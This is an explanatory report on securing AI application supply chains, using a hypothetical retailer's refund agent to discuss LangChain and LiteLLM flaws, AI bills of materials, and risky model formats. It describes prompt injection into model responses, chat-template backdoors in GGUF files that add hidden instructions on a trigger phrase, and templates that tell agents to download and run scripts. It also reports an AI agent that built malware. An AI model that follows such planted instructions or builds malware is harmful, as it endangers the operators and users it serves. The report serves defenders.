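# Securing AI application supply chains: lessons from industry case studies

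## What AI applications are built from and where the case evidence comes from

An AI application is software that uses an AI model for part of its work, such as answering a customer or summarising a contract. The company that runs it usually wrote only a small part of it. Other organisations supply the model, the ready-made code around it, the tools it calls and the services it runs on, and much of this is downloaded automatically. The *AI application supply chain* is all the outside models, data, software packages, tools and services that the application is built from or calls, and the routes by which they arrive.

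Concern about software supply chains predates AI applications. Attackers infected Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers, including government agencies, downloaded the infected software. Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, use that incident to show how widely the effects of one compromised component can spread. AI applications face the same risk and also contain some kinds of components that ordinary software lacks.

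### One request through a customer-service agent

An imaginary online retailer has a customer-service *agent*, an AI system that can take actions by calling tools as well as producing text. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The retailer's own developers wrote the chat page, which runs on servers rented from a cloud company.

The message goes first to an orchestration framework, the code that controls the order of steps. LangChain and LlamaIndex are two common open-source frameworks. The framework collects the conversation so far, fetches the refund policy from a document store and adds a description of the available tools. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes the remaining steps for a company chatbot. A registry supplies the current version of the prompt, a shared gateway sends the request to the model,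 and a validator checks the structure of the response. This design treats the response as untrusted until it passes, and the application reports an error after too many failed attempts. A structural check can still pass a response with the wrong refund amount.

The shared gateway is an *AI gateway*, which is software that sits between applications and several model providers and usually holds the keys for all of those providers. Suppose the retailer uses LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from the company BerriAI, according to Real Python's *LiteLLM*. LiteLLM's website advertises one interface to more than 100 model providers. The provider keys stay in the gateway, and each application or person gets a substitute key with a budget and a rate limit. These keys are *credentials*, meaning any password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. Keeping them in one place makes them easier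 to manage but also makes the gateway an attractive target, as the LiteLLM compromises of 2026 showed.

Next, the retailer needs a model. It can rent one from a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which runs the model on its own machines. Or it can download large files containing *model weights*, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and run the model itself. It would probably get these files from a *model hub*, a site where people publish and download models. The best known is Hugging Face, which has more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

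A retailer that rents a component does not have to check a file, but the supplier can change the component at any time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes hosted models as a new form of dependency whose behaviour may change without explicit version control. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. That was a single narrow task and no attacker was involved, but a retailer that had tuned its refund prompts to a model's old behaviour could have a similar problem.

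The model now requests the order lookup through an *MCP server*, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Under the first version of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Server Features* (2024), a server can offer prompt templates, data for the model to read, and tools, which are functions the model can run. This server might come from the firm that sells the retailer its order system, or from a stranger with a public code repository. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the protocol's developer kits above 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure is a poor guide to the number of users.

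The agent may also load a *skill*, which is a bundle of instructions, often with scripts, for a type of task such as handling a warranty claim. Much of a skill can be ordinary prose, but that prose still steers what the agent does.

All of this is built on *packages*, units of reusable software that developers publish on registries such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). A *dependency* is a package that other software needs in order to run, directly or through another package. Companies write some packages, and volunteers write many others. Cesarano and Monperrus, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies. Following those to their own dependencies gave 11,508 packages. Together, the projects and packages contained about 392 million lines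 of code, with nearly four lines from dependencies for every line in the projects themselves.

The retailer's agent would need less than that, because the reference stack also covers data collection and model training, but the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++. The exact total matters less than the fact that the retailer's staff did not choose most of the code the retailer trusts.

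### Data, model, application and infrastructure

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS, sorts these components into four parts in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). The retailer's agent fits this division roughly as follows.

| Part | In the retailer's agent | A threat the Coalition lists |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Refund policies, product documents, the index the agent searches | Someone manipulates an outside source that the agent reads |
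| Model | The rented model, or downloaded weights | Someone alters the weights after training |
| Application | Chat code, orchestration framework, packages, MCP servers, skills | A library contains malicious code |
| Infrastructure | Cloud servers, the AI gateway, build systems | A component has more access than its job requires |

The categories overlap. The Coalition discusses document retrieval under both data and application, and packages appear in every row. It also distinguishes making a model from building it into a product. The retailer does only the second, but it inherits any problems from the first. Of the threats the Coalition describes, documents with hidden instructions have the least precedent in older software. An attacker who gets such a document to the agent does not need to break into a network, because the agent is designed to read documents and act on them.

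Cesarano and Monperrus divide the chain differently from the table. They put shared software for building, deploying and monitoring in its own layer because a failure there can affect all the others. This layer accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the projects chosen for their stack. It includes *release pipelines*, the automated steps that build, sign and publish a software version. The retailer and every supplier in the example have one.

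### Three ways a component can fail

The simplest failure is an accidental flaw in a legitimate component that attackers can exploit. LangChain has had such a flaw. Maintainers publish a corrected version, and users have to check whether they run the faulty one and, if so, replace it, preferably soon.

A malicious component that poses as a good one calls for a different response, because no corrected version will exist. Ladisa and colleagues give the example of a package called "dajngo", which people might install by mistyping the name of the web framework Django. Other impostors add a plausible ending to a familiar name or use a well-known company's name. The method takes little effort because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the real project. Users can protect themselves by checking, before installation, who published the component and whether it is the one they meant to get. The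 same check applies to a model, an MCP server or a skill with an official-looking name.

An attacker can also take over a trusted component. The name and publisher are still correct, and even the signature may be valid, because the project's own systems produced it. Ladisa and colleagues describe three points of entry: the source code, the build, and the distribution of the finished package. In earlier research that they cite, account theft at the distribution stage was the second most common attack, after packages that exploit mistyped names. Checking a component's identity does little against a takeover. Delaying new releases and restricting what any one component can reach helps more.

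These defences conflict. A team that installs every update within the hour repairs accidental flaws fastest, but it is also among the first to install a hijacked release. *Pinning* means locking a component to an exact version or file hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) so that it cannot change without notice. This blocks the hijacked release but leaves known flaws in place. A *cooldown* requires a team to wait until a new release has been public for a set time before installing it. This gives other people a chance to spot malware, but it delays urgent repairs unless the team makes exceptions.

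Real cases do not always fit a single category. An attacker can publish a useful package, let it gain users for months and then make it malicious. From the outside this looks like a takeover, although the attacker controlled the package from the start. The distinction is still useful because a control that works well against one kind of failure may do nothing against another, a difference that general talk of "supply chain risk" hides. In its top ten risks for web applications, the security foundation OWASP used to limit this category to vulnerable and outdated components. In November 2025, it widened the category to "Software Supply Chain Failures" and ranked it third, according to ThaiCERT's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Highlights Supply Chain Risks and Misconfiguration of Systems* (2025).

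Developers seem unsure whether they are protected against supply chain attacks. In a 2021 survey of 134 developers by Ladisa and colleagues, about 90% knew that attackers publish their own malicious packages, and 64% knew that attackers can tamper with a legitimate package while it is being built. For all but one of the main types of attack, most respondents could not say whether they had any protection. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts, who may well have been better informed than most developers.

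### What ordinary software security already offered

Software teams had tools for much of this before AI applications arrived. A *bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the components in a product (an SBOM for software, an AI-BOM when it includes models and data). A *signature* is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a key or identity approved a file and that the file has not changed since. A *provenance record* is a statement, usually signed, of how, where and from which source a file was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades builds by how far a user can rely on that record. In its *Build* track, Level 0 has no requirements. Level 1 requires a record, which may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record, so a user who checks it can detect tampering after the build.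 Level 3 also guards against tampering during the build by requiring the service to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key away from the steps that the project's own developers define. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added a track for how projects manage and review source code. A track for dependencies was still in development.

None of these build levels measures code quality, so a package can reach Level 3 even if it contains an accidental flaw or its author intended harm from the start. Ngo, a Microsoft employee writing for the industry body SAFECode, notes that a software bill of materials (SBOM) for an AI system may omit the training data, the pre-trained models and the weights. Google thinks existing security measures largely carry over to AI, while Cesarano and Monperrus hold that the main integrity mechanisms do not.

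### Who writes the case studies

Companies seldom run controlled experiments on their own defences, so the evidence on whether a control works comes mostly from accounts of particular events.

The most useful source is usually the post-mortem, the victim organisation's own account of what happened. Only the victim has the internal logs and knows which safeguards were switched on, who noticed the problem and how long the repair took. But it also has customers to reassure and may face lawsuits, which can affect what it discloses. "We found no evidence of further access" can mean that the attacker went no further, or that nobody kept the logs that would have shown it.

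Security vendors publish analyses of the same events, often within hours. They are good at analysing malicious code, and other researchers with a copy of the file can check their work. A vendor with many customers may also see a whole campaign when each victim sees only part of it. But vendors generally have to guess what happened inside a victim's systems, and because they sell security products, they have a reason to exaggerate the threat and present their own kind of product as the answer. Some vendor work also includes people from other companies. InfoQ's *top open source software risks* (2023) reports that a 2023 ranking of open-source risks promoted by the vendor Endor Labs involved people from HashiCorp, Adobe and Palo Alto Networks. The ranking puts known vulnerabilities first, ahead of compromised packages and name confusion. It reflects the judgement of informed people, several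 of whose employers also sell security products, rather than a measurement of the risks.

A customer story, in which a vendor describes with the customer's approval how well its product worked, is weaker evidence. It can establish that a real company runs a certain control at a certain scale, which is useful when readers doubt that anyone can. Vendors rarely mention what the company did before or what the product missed, and they don't publish stories about customers who gave up on the product.

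Industry bodies such as the Coalition for Secure AI publish reports that pool the experience of many firms. These reports are useful for common terms and lists of things to consider, but they contain less about results. For example, the Coalition's threat tables give a mitigation and an impact for each threat but don't cite incidents. Members also have their own products, and Ngo's article for SAFECode mentions Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry several times as an example of a place to train or obtain models.

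Published cases are not a representative sample of attacks. Undetected attacks go unreported, attacks that a control stops usually do too, and victims may settle matters privately. Attacks on public packages are probably overrepresented because outsiders can download and inspect the evidence, whereas a break-in at a hosted service is visible mainly to the host.

Academic work inherits some of this slant. Ladisa and colleagues turned to blogs, white papers and incident reports to cover as many real attacks as they could, and Cesarano and Monperrus rely on the vendors Wiz and JFrog for two of their opening incidents. Percentages need particular care. SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Security* repeats a figure from the vendor Rapid7 that 56% of catalogued vulnerabilities are exploited within seven days of disclosure. As far as anyone can tell, most catalogued vulnerabilities are never exploited,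 so the figure can only describe a selected group. A well-documented case can show that a control failed and how, but not how often it fails across all the companies that use it.

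## Listing the components and finding known flaws

When maintainers fix a flaw in a package, every company that uses the package has to find its own copies before it can replace them. The online retailer with the refund agent would have to search every package that the agent depends on, directly or indirectly. On 30 January 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a case study about such a search. It concerns langchain-core, the package underneath the LangChain framework, and a flaw recorded as CVE-2025-68664 in the public CVE list of known vulnerabilities.

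The flaw, nicknamed LangGrinch, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The researcher who reported it, writing for the security firm Cyata, stressed that it was in LangChain's core, not an optional add-on. LangChain received the report on 4 December 2025 and acknowledged it the next day, according to eWEEK's *LangChain AI Vulnerability Exposes Millions of Apps*. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025) dates LangChain's advisory to 23 December.

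### How user data passed for a trusted object

Serialization turns the objects in a program's memory into text that the program can store or send, and deserialization turns that text back into objects. LangChain has its own text format for this, which uses a reserved key, "lc", to distinguish LangChain's own objects, such as a prompt template, from ordinary data, such as a customer's order number. The loading function rebuilds a LangChain object from any dictionary (a set of named values) that contains this key and leaves other dictionaries as plain data.

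Two functions, dumps() and dumpd(), write the text. They failed to escape user dictionaries containing the key "lc", meaning they did not mark them as ordinary data. An attacker who could get such a dictionary into the application's data could therefore make the loading function treat it as a trusted object.

The attack needs a dictionary, but the retailer's customers type sentences, so it takes an extra step. LangChain's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), describes the most common route. A model's response has fields besides the visible text, and an attacker can influence them through prompt injection, which is text that steers the model away from its instructions. Some LangChain functions serialize the whole response while streaming it to the user and then read it back. A customer's message can therefore reach the loading function through the model's response, and a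 developer who checks only what customers type would miss the attack.

According to Microsoft, an attacker could obtain secrets held in environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts, often including its keys), create objects of classes that the developer never meant to use, and trigger side effects by creating them. LangChain's advisory supports all three claims but sets limits on them. The loading function exposed environment variables only when the secrets_from_env setting was on, which was the default. It also created objects only from classes in three groups of LangChain's own code, because an earlier check blocked everything else. Some of those classes make network calls or access files when an object is created.

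Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* goes further and warns of arbitrary code execution, which could let an attacker run any program. LangChain leaves this out of its impact statement, but warns elsewhere in the advisory that Jinja2 templates can run arbitrary Python code. The corrected version blocks these templates by default. Red Hat's reading therefore seems possible for some applications, but theft of keys is better documented.

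### Searching for the affected versions

Microsoft's first recommendation is to upgrade langchain-core to 0.3.81 or later on the 0.3 line, or to 1.2.5 or later on the 1.x line. It also supplies a query for the software inventory in its Defender product. The query finds software with "langchain" in its name and flags versions before 0.3.81 and 1.x versions before 1.2.5.

The table below shows the results for four versions around the boundaries. The third column shows whether OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source packages, lists the version in its Python record for this flaw, as last modified on 1 July 2026.

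| langchain-core version | Microsoft's query | OSV's Python record | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3.80 | Flagged | Listed | Vulnerable |
| 0.3.81 | Not flagged | Not listed | Corrected |
| 1.2.4 | Flagged | Not listed | Vulnerable |
| 1.2.5 | Not flagged | Not listed | Corrected |

The query classifies all four versions correctly. The OSV record misclassifies 1.2.4 because it lists only one affected range, from the first release up to 0.3.81, and so treats every later version as safe. The US national database, NVD, lists both corrected versions, and INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the missing range as 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. A scanner that relied on OSV's Python record alone would have reported the retailer's vulnerable application as safe. The error was in the list of flaws, so a complete component list would not have helped.

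Microsoft's query has weaknesses too. It searches for "langchain" rather than "langchain-core", so it also matches companion packages such as langchain-openai, which have their own version numbers. It would flag langchain-openai 1.1.0 even on a machine where langchain-core has been patched. It probably also misses a few test releases. OSV lists 0.3.56rc1 as affected, but the query fails when it tries to read "56rc1" as a whole number. Few companies run test releases in production, so the false alarms are the bigger problem.

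LangChain's JavaScript edition had a parallel flaw, CVE-2025-68665, as eWEEK reports. A team that runs both editions needs a separate check for it.

A correct match shows only that a vulnerable version is on a machine. It is more useful to know whether untrusted data can reach the flawed function, and someone has to read the application's code to find out. LangChain lists twelve patterns of use that expose an application. One is using version 1 of a streaming function called astream_events, while version 2 is safe. An argument selects the version, so two teams could build the same kind of chatbot with the same package and only one would be exposed. Other patterns involve loading saved documents, cached responses or shared prompts from sources the team doesn't control.

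The corrected LangChain release turns off secrets_from_env and allows only approved classes, and LangChain says most users need no code changes. But a developer whose application breaks after the upgrade can turn the old setting back on with one word, and a version check would still report the application as corrected.

Microsoft's post is a worked example. It reports no attack, names no affected company, and gives no count of customers who had the vulnerable version. It is also partly an advertisement, since three of its four recommendations are ways to use Defender for Cloud, some of which require particular paid plans. At publication, Defender's scanners covered containers and virtual machines, with other platforms to follow. Microsoft does describe a sign of an actual attack, which is a LangChain process that reads sensitive environment variables or opens unexpected network connections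 just after a model interaction. But the query in the post checks only versions, so a team would have to write its own to detect that behaviour.

The method is still useful. Any inventory tool can run the same comparison, and the retailer could do it without Microsoft's product by reading its applications' lock files, which record the package versions each one installs. The search takes minutes if the list already exists, but examining each match is harder.

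### A failed key check in LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the retailer's AI gateway, had a flaw in 2026 that attackers exploited. The flaw, CVE-2026-59822, was an accidental error in how the legitimate program checked callers. It is separate from the malicious LiteLLM releases of that year, which resulted from takeovers of the project's publishing process.

LiteLLM can pass requests on to MCP servers. A caller proves its identity with a token in the request header. The problem arose because LiteLLM accepted two kinds of token there. It could check its own keys itself, but it was supposed to forward OAuth2 tokens, which are issued by another service, to the MCP server for checking.

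Corgea, a security vendor, traces the error through the code. LiteLLM first tested whether the token was one of its own keys. If the test failed, it treated the token as an OAuth2 token and created an empty identity record so that the request could continue, without checking whether the MCP server in question used OAuth2. If the server did not, the token went unchecked and the later steps accepted the empty record as an authenticated session, even if the token was a single made-up character.

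LiteLLM's advisory, listed in OSV as *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), acknowledges that an attacker could then list and call the tools behind the gateway. For the retailer, these might include the order lookup and, if the agent can issue refunds, the refund tool. Version 1.84.0 allows the exception only when every MCP server in the request is set up for OAuth2, and rejects the request otherwise. Teams that couldn't upgrade immediately could block the MCP addresses at the network edge.

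Evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaw built up over about two months. Wiz, the security vendor whose researchers found the flaw, dates its public disclosure to 30 June in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. On 9 July the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rated the flaw for its entry in the CVE list, recording no known exploitation but noting that an attack could be automated. Wiz then saw attackers use the flaw against its honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attacks, during a 90-day observation period, but it gives no date for the first attempt. On 2 September CISA added the flaw and six others to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

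Honeypot traffic shows that attackers tried to exploit the flaw, but not that they harmed a company with it. In one example that Wiz published, the attacker only asked which models were available. CISA's listing is firmer evidence, because the agency adds an entry only when there is evidence of active exploitation.

A week after the listing, Cohen and Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, described a Wiz scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. They confirmed that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of them. They also found that 9.6% of the gateways accepted the default administrator key or required no key. Upgrading the software does not replace a default key, and an ordinary component list does not show that one is in use.

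The default keys made another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-59821, much worse. This flaw let anyone with administrator access run code on the gateway's machine, and if the gateway still used the default administrator key, anyone could get that access with the key printed in the manual. LiteLLM had fixed the flaw in version 1.82.0, so a gateway on version 1.83 was safe from it but still exposed by the failed key check.

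Attackers also combined flaws across packages. Wiz describes a third LiteLLM flaw, in the functions that test an MCP server's settings. Attackers could combine it with a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses indirectly, to run code without logging in. Researchers outside Wiz have linked this combination to the ransomware group Qilin. A retailer that listed LiteLLM but not the packages it relies on would have missed the Starlette flaw.

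### Deciding which flaw to fix first

The retailer needs more than severity scores to decide whether to fix the LangChain flaw (9.3) or the LiteLLM flaw (8.8) first. The half-point gap means little because the scores come from different versions of the scoring system. More importantly, each score rates a flaw in general and does not account for the retailer's own setup.

CISA has moved US federal agencies away from ranking by score. Its directive BOD 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, requires agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, summarises the four factors that set the order:

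- whether the affected system is exposed to the public
- whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw
- whether they can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack gives them

According to CISA's summary, the most urgent flaws are those that are listed in its catalogue of exploited flaws, affect publicly exposed systems, and give an attacker total control. The directive also sets out when agencies must check whether someone broke in before the flaw was fixed. Private companies don't have to follow the directive, but CISA encourages them to.

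The LiteLLM flaw meets the first three conditions on any gateway that faces the internet. On the fourth, CISA's July rating was only "partial", because the attacker gets the gateway's tools but not the machine it runs on. That distinction may matter little to the retailer, since an attacker with access to a tool that pays refunds can steal money without controlling the machine. An AI gateway usually has a great deal connected to it, and a team has to judge impact by those connections, which no outside agency can know.

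So the retailer should normally repair an exposed LiteLLM gateway first, on the same day if possible. The order could reverse if the gateway is reachable only from inside the company and has no MCP servers, while the public chat page uses the vulnerable LangChain streaming function with the old settings. Strangers could then reach the LangChain flaw but not the LiteLLM one, and the retailer shouldn't delay the LangChain repair just because no attacks have been reported.

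Waiting for CISA's catalogue can also delay fixes. The LiteLLM flaw was public for about nine weeks before CISA listed it. Wiz found that attackers often start targeting open-source AI tools as soon as a correction appears in the public code, before the flaw has a CVE number. Wiz sells a service that watches for this, but a correction in public code does show anyone who reads it where the error was. Other lists can be quicker than CISA's. *LiteLLM LiteLLM* (Torres, 2026) reports three newer LiteLLM flaws that the company VulnCheck lists as exploited and CISA does not. VulnCheck relies on public reports of attacks, which Torres did not confirm.

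Upgrading once isn't enough, either. On 6 December 2026, the threat-monitoring service OffSeq described another critical flaw in LiteLLM, which lets someone read files without logging in. It affects every version before 1.103.10, including 1.84.0, which fixed the earlier flaw. A team that upgraded in July and then stopped checking LiteLLM would be exposed again. Teams have to keep comparing their components with known flaws, preferably automatically and every day.

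### Adding models, data and prompts to the list

Both searches so far concern packages, for which an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) works reasonably well. The US telecommunications agency NTIA set out the minimum contents of an SBOM in 2021: the supplier, name and version of each component, any other identifiers, how the components depend on one another, who made the list and when. In August 2025 CISA published a draft revision that adds, among other things, a file hash and the licence. These fields can identify a file of model weights, but they do not record the data the model was trained on or which other model it was derived from.

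An AI-BOM adds that information. If researchers find that someone tampered with a popular dataset, the retailer can search for models trained on it. If a base model (a general model that developers adapt for particular tasks) has a defect, the retailer can find every model derived from it. An AI-BOM can also record the application's prompts, the tools its agent may call, and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a base model's behaviour. Recording prompts is useful because a new prompt can change what an agent does as much as a new package can, and package scanners don't detect prompt changes.

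The two dominant formats for listing components are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX 1.5, released in 2023, added a component type for machine-learning models and a model card that describes the model's task, datasets and limitations. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added separate profiles for AI and for datasets. It records links between items, so an entry can record that a model was trained on a particular dataset.

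Suppose the retailer has adapted a downloaded model to sort refund requests. A shortened CycloneDX entry, with invented names, might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "refund-sorter",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "example-base-8b",
        "version": "1.1"
      }
    ]
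  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text-classification",
      "datasets": [
        { "type": "dataset", "name": "refund-requests-2025" }
      ]
    }
  },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "retailer:adapter", "value": "warranty-adapter 0.4" },
    { "name": "retailer:prompt", "value": "refund-prompt 17" },
    { "name": "retailer:tool", "value": "order-lookup 3.2" }
  ]
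}
```

The "ancestors" field names the base model. The last three lines use custom properties that the retailer named itself, so another company's scanner would not recognize them. Separate entries for the adapter and the tool would be tidier and would let a scanner match them against known flaws. A full entry would also include the hash of the weights, because the version number alone cannot confirm which weights are in use.

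The format has fields for facts the retailer may not have. The retailer knows which refund requests it used, but it depends on the base model's developer for everything earlier, and many developers publish little about their training data. To be accurate, the retailer has to leave a field empty or mark it unknown when the information is missing.

Even for packages, a long list can be incomplete. Cesarano and Monperrus's count, for example, is missing C and C++ dependencies, and much of the code that runs models quickly is written in those languages. A list compiled from a company's code also omits anything staff connected without telling anyone, such as an unapproved MCP server.

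### Hosted models that change under the same name

A rented model is harder to list than a downloaded one because the retailer has no file to hash, and the name in its settings may be an alias that the provider redirects to a newer model. Some providers also offer dated versions, which are the better choice for anything that handles money. However, the retailer cannot verify that a dated name still refers to the same model, and the provider may change the filters or serving software around the model without changing the name. Providers also retire old versions, so the retailer can usually only postpone a change.

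The AI-BOM entry for a rented model should therefore record the provider, the exact model name requested, the date and, most importantly, the result of the retailer's latest test. For this test, the retailer could keep 200 past refund requests with known correct decisions and run them through the model each night.

Some variation is normal because a model can answer the same question differently on different nights. If the model usually gets 190 of the 200 right and its errors are independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about three or less (one standard deviation). A score of 186 is no cause for concern, but 170 almost certainly means that something has changed. The retailer would have to rule out changes to its own prompts and documents before concluding that the model had changed.

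Such a test finds only the changes it covers. The refund decisions could stay just as accurate while the model became easier to manipulate through a customer's message, so some of the 200 requests should include manipulation attempts.

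## Checking a third-party model before loading it

The online retailer can inspect a model it downloads, unlike one it rents. Suppose it wants to replace the base model behind its refund sorter with a newer one from Hugging Face. The files could run harmful code on the retailer's machines when the application loads or uses the model. Even if the files contain no harmful code, somebody could have planted behaviour in the weights, such as approving any refund request that includes a certain phrase. The retailer can avoid much of the risk from harmful code by choosing the right file format, but planted behaviour is much harder to find.

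### Why loading a pickle file can run a program

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and for years it was the usual way to share a model. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into those that import a function or class by name, those that call it, and those that change an existing object. An ordinary model may need all of these to rebuild its layers. An attacker can use them to import the function that runs operating-system commands and then call it, so the harmful command runs while the model is loading.

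Like the LangChain flaw, pickle lets a file create objects that the developer never meant to create. That flaw was a mistake in one package, but pickle works this way by design, so no update can remove the danger. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* recommends avoiding the format but says it is likely to stay in use for some time. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including some published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A retailer that refuses pickle can therefore still use about nine in ten popular repositories.

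The main alternative for weights is safetensors, a format from Hugging Face. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, shape and position of each tensor (an array of numbers), followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so loading a file only reads data.

But safetensors protects only the weights, and a model repository contains other files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that the security firm JFrog reported on 24 November 2026. The model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's own Python files. Anyone who loaded the model with trust_remote_code=True ran those files, which stole credentials, before the library read any weights. JFrog traced the upload to an AI agent that had tested the code on its own machine and so published its own keys.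 A second model from the same account had no weights at all, and Hugging Face did not flag it. The hub disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Some legitimate models also need trust_remote_code because the standard library does not include their design. Their Python files should be reviewed like any other outside code.

Some frameworks offer a restricted way of loading instead. With the setting weights_only=True, PyTorch accepts only tensors and simple types from a pickle file. This is safer, but restricted loaders have flaws of their own. PyTorch 2.6 fixed one (CVE-2025-32434) that let a crafted file run code despite the setting. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loading methods that frameworks promote as secure, each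 of which let an attacker run any code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, which describes models in JSON, a plain data format. The retailer should therefore include the loading library in its daily check for known flaws, even if it accepts only data formats.

### The program inside a GGUF file

People who run language models on their own machines often use GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file for programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. The weights are usually quantized, or rounded to fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that model makers tend to publish the full-precision weights and leave volunteers to produce the GGUF versions. A retailer that trusts the maker may therefore still depend on a volunteer it doesn't know.

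A GGUF file stores the model's weights as plain data, but it usually also includes a small program called a chat template. On every request, the template combines the system instructions, the customer's message and the earlier replies into the single text the model reads, with markers to show who wrote what. Templates are usually written in Jinja2, which could run Python code in the LangChain case. Runtimes written in C++, such as llama.cpp, use a restricted version that doesn't run on Python, so the template cannot start a program on the machine, but it can still add instructions to the prompt that never appear in the chat window.

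Fogel and colleagues, who work for the security vendor Pillar Security and for Fujitsu, measured how well such hidden instructions work. They added fewer than ten lines to each template and did not change the weights. When the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase, the template put the attacker's instruction ahead of everything else in the prompt. They tested 18 models from seven families on four runtimes. With the trigger, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15%, and models included a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the researchers measured no loss of quality. Filters that inspect what the user types cannot find the instruction, because the template adds it. The altered files also passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans.

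But a template is short enough to read. Fogel and colleagues found that Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates. The retailer can compare the template in its download with the one the maker published and read any lines that differ. A difference does not prove an attack, since volunteers also correct mistakes in templates. The retailer has to check the downloaded file itself because, as Pillar Security warned in July 2025, an attacker can make the hub's page display a clean template while the download contains a different one.

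### Five malicious GGUF models in November 2026

Attackers were using poisoned templates on Hugging Face by late 2026. On 26 November, a researcher at the open-source security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 2,428 downloads by the next day. The number of infected machines is unknown, and the title overstates the result because one person can download a file many times and a download doesn't necessarily cause an infection.

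An account named Mir2k published two of the models. After the last tensor, each file contained a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. GGUF runtimes read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so they ignored the extra bytes and the models worked normally. The safetensors loader would have rejected such a file because it requires the tensors to fill the file exactly.

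The attacker first uploaded both models with clean templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. Loading the model did not start the trojan, but a user who copied and ran the command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. Copies downloaded before the change contained the trojan but lacked this instruction.

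The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model under different names. If a message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. These three models accounted for 482 of the downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). This attack is more worrying for an agent's owner than the Mir2k one because nobody has to paste anything. It works if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands.

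All five models were still online when Düzgün published. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled them within about a day for breaching its content policy, by which time they had been downloaded 2,807 times. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed on 29 November that all five were disabled, but it also reported a copy in Ollama's public library with 173 downloads and the same file hash as one of the malicious models. A takedown on one hub does not remove copies from other hubs or from the computers of people who already have the file.

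Five in 3.27 million is a tiny share, but the scan looked only for tampered GGUF files. Searches for harmful pickle files have found more.

### What hub scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face runs several scanners on its hub. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for known malware. PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file imports, and the hub also shows results from the vendors Protect AI and JFrog. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, ClamAV scans every file each time it changes. Cisco, which supplies an updated ClamAV for the hub, also promises to cover every public file. But KIberblick found a limit of 2 GB per file in the hub's documentation in late November. If that limit applies, ClamAV skips most useful language models, since even nine billion weights at four bits each take up 4.5 GB.

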